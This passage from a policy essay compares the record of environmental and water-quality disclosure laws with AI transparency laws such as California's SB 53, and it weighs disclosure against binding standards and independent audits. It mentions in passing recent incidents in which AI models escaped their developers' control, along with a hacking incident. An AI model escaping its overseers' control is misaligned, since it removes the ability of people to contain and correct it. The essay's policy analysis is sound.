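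In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

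The register probably caused some of that fall, but nobody can say how much. No comparable figures exist from before the law, and every large factory had to report, so researchers have no good comparison group. Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990, which may explain part of the fall.

Some of the reported improvement wasn't real. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from EPA monitors. Large reported reductions didn't always match what the monitors measured. For lead and nitric acid, the reported numbers also had an unnatural pattern of first digits, a common sign of invented or heavily rounded figures. The researchers could find this out only because the government had independent monitors.

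### When disclosure worked

A study of drinking water offers the best evidence for foundation models, because customers couldn't switch suppliers. From 1998, American water companies had to produce yearly reports on contaminants, and larger ones had to mail them to every customer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). Among those that had to mail the reports, violations of water standards fell by 30% to 44%. The suppliers may have feared complaints, politicians or embarrassment.

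So disclosure can change what a company does even when customers have no alternative, but only if somebody can put pressure on the company. With trans fat the pressure came from shoppers and lawyers, and with toxic chemicals it came partly from investors. The successful policies also required figures that people could compare, such as grams per serving or pounds per year, whereas a phrase like "publicly available online content" would have achieved little.

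For disclosure to change what companies did, they also had to be able to afford to improve. Manufacturers could replace an oil, and many factories could waste fewer chemicals. A developer can respect more websites' opt-outs or test a model for longer, but it may be unable to compete without training on copyrighted text. Shen and colleagues suspect that any model needs such text to write news well. If so, a customer who objects has no better model to choose.

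Disclosure worked best alongside other regulation. The water reports listed violations of legal limits, which gave readers a standard to judge by, whereas a system card usually compares a model with limits the developer chose.

### Disclosure first, or binding standards?

Supporters' case for requiring disclosure first rests on the evidence dilemma. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a blueprint for other governments that face this dilemma. If legislators instead wrote today's tests into law, companies might spend years passing tests that no longer measured anything important.

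The approach has been popular with legislators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but argues that the law's value will depend on how well California carries it out.

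On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals told the Senate's leaders that disclosure wasn't enough. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asks Congress to require independent audits, to have the government set binding safety standards, and to let states go further. Signatories include Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, also signed, so some of the disclosure law's backers now think disclosure is insufficient.

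The coalition mainly cites the summer's incidents. It argues that companies haven't been fully open about models that escaped their control, and that the public can't tell whether companies keep their promises. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to veto his stricter bill in 2024. In Europe, Uuk reports, researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament have urged the EU in a separate letter to verify what developers declare about their compute and test results.

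The two sides disagree more about standards than about verification. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the California report that proposed the "trust but verify" approach warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave tobacco companies as an example. The Carnegie writers also want stronger outside evaluation and don't think policy should stop at SB 53. The legislature left mandatory audits out of SB 53, so the law's record so far is little evidence of how the full approach would work.

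Whether there is enough evidence to set standards may depend on the danger. The summer's incidents provide enough for some fairly specific rules, such as requiring a company to isolate a model from the internet while testing its hacking skills and to report any escape. Legislators can't learn from those incidents how persuasive a model may safely be, or what score on a biology test should block a release. A binding limit based on a poor test could stop a harmless model or give official approval to a dangerous one.

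Disclosure laws produce useful evidence only if they require the right reports, and SB 53's reporting requirements didn't cover the Hugging Face hack. Waiting for evidence from disclosures also has drawbacks. The FDA decided to prohibit the main source of trans fat nine years after trans fat labels first became compulsory, and the ingredient didn't change in that time. But AI developers release new models every few months, so one year's reports may describe models that few people still use.

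Auditors could start work before governments agree on standards by checking whether a company follows its own framework. But a company that expects such an audit has a reason to promise less, which is a good argument for government standards as well.
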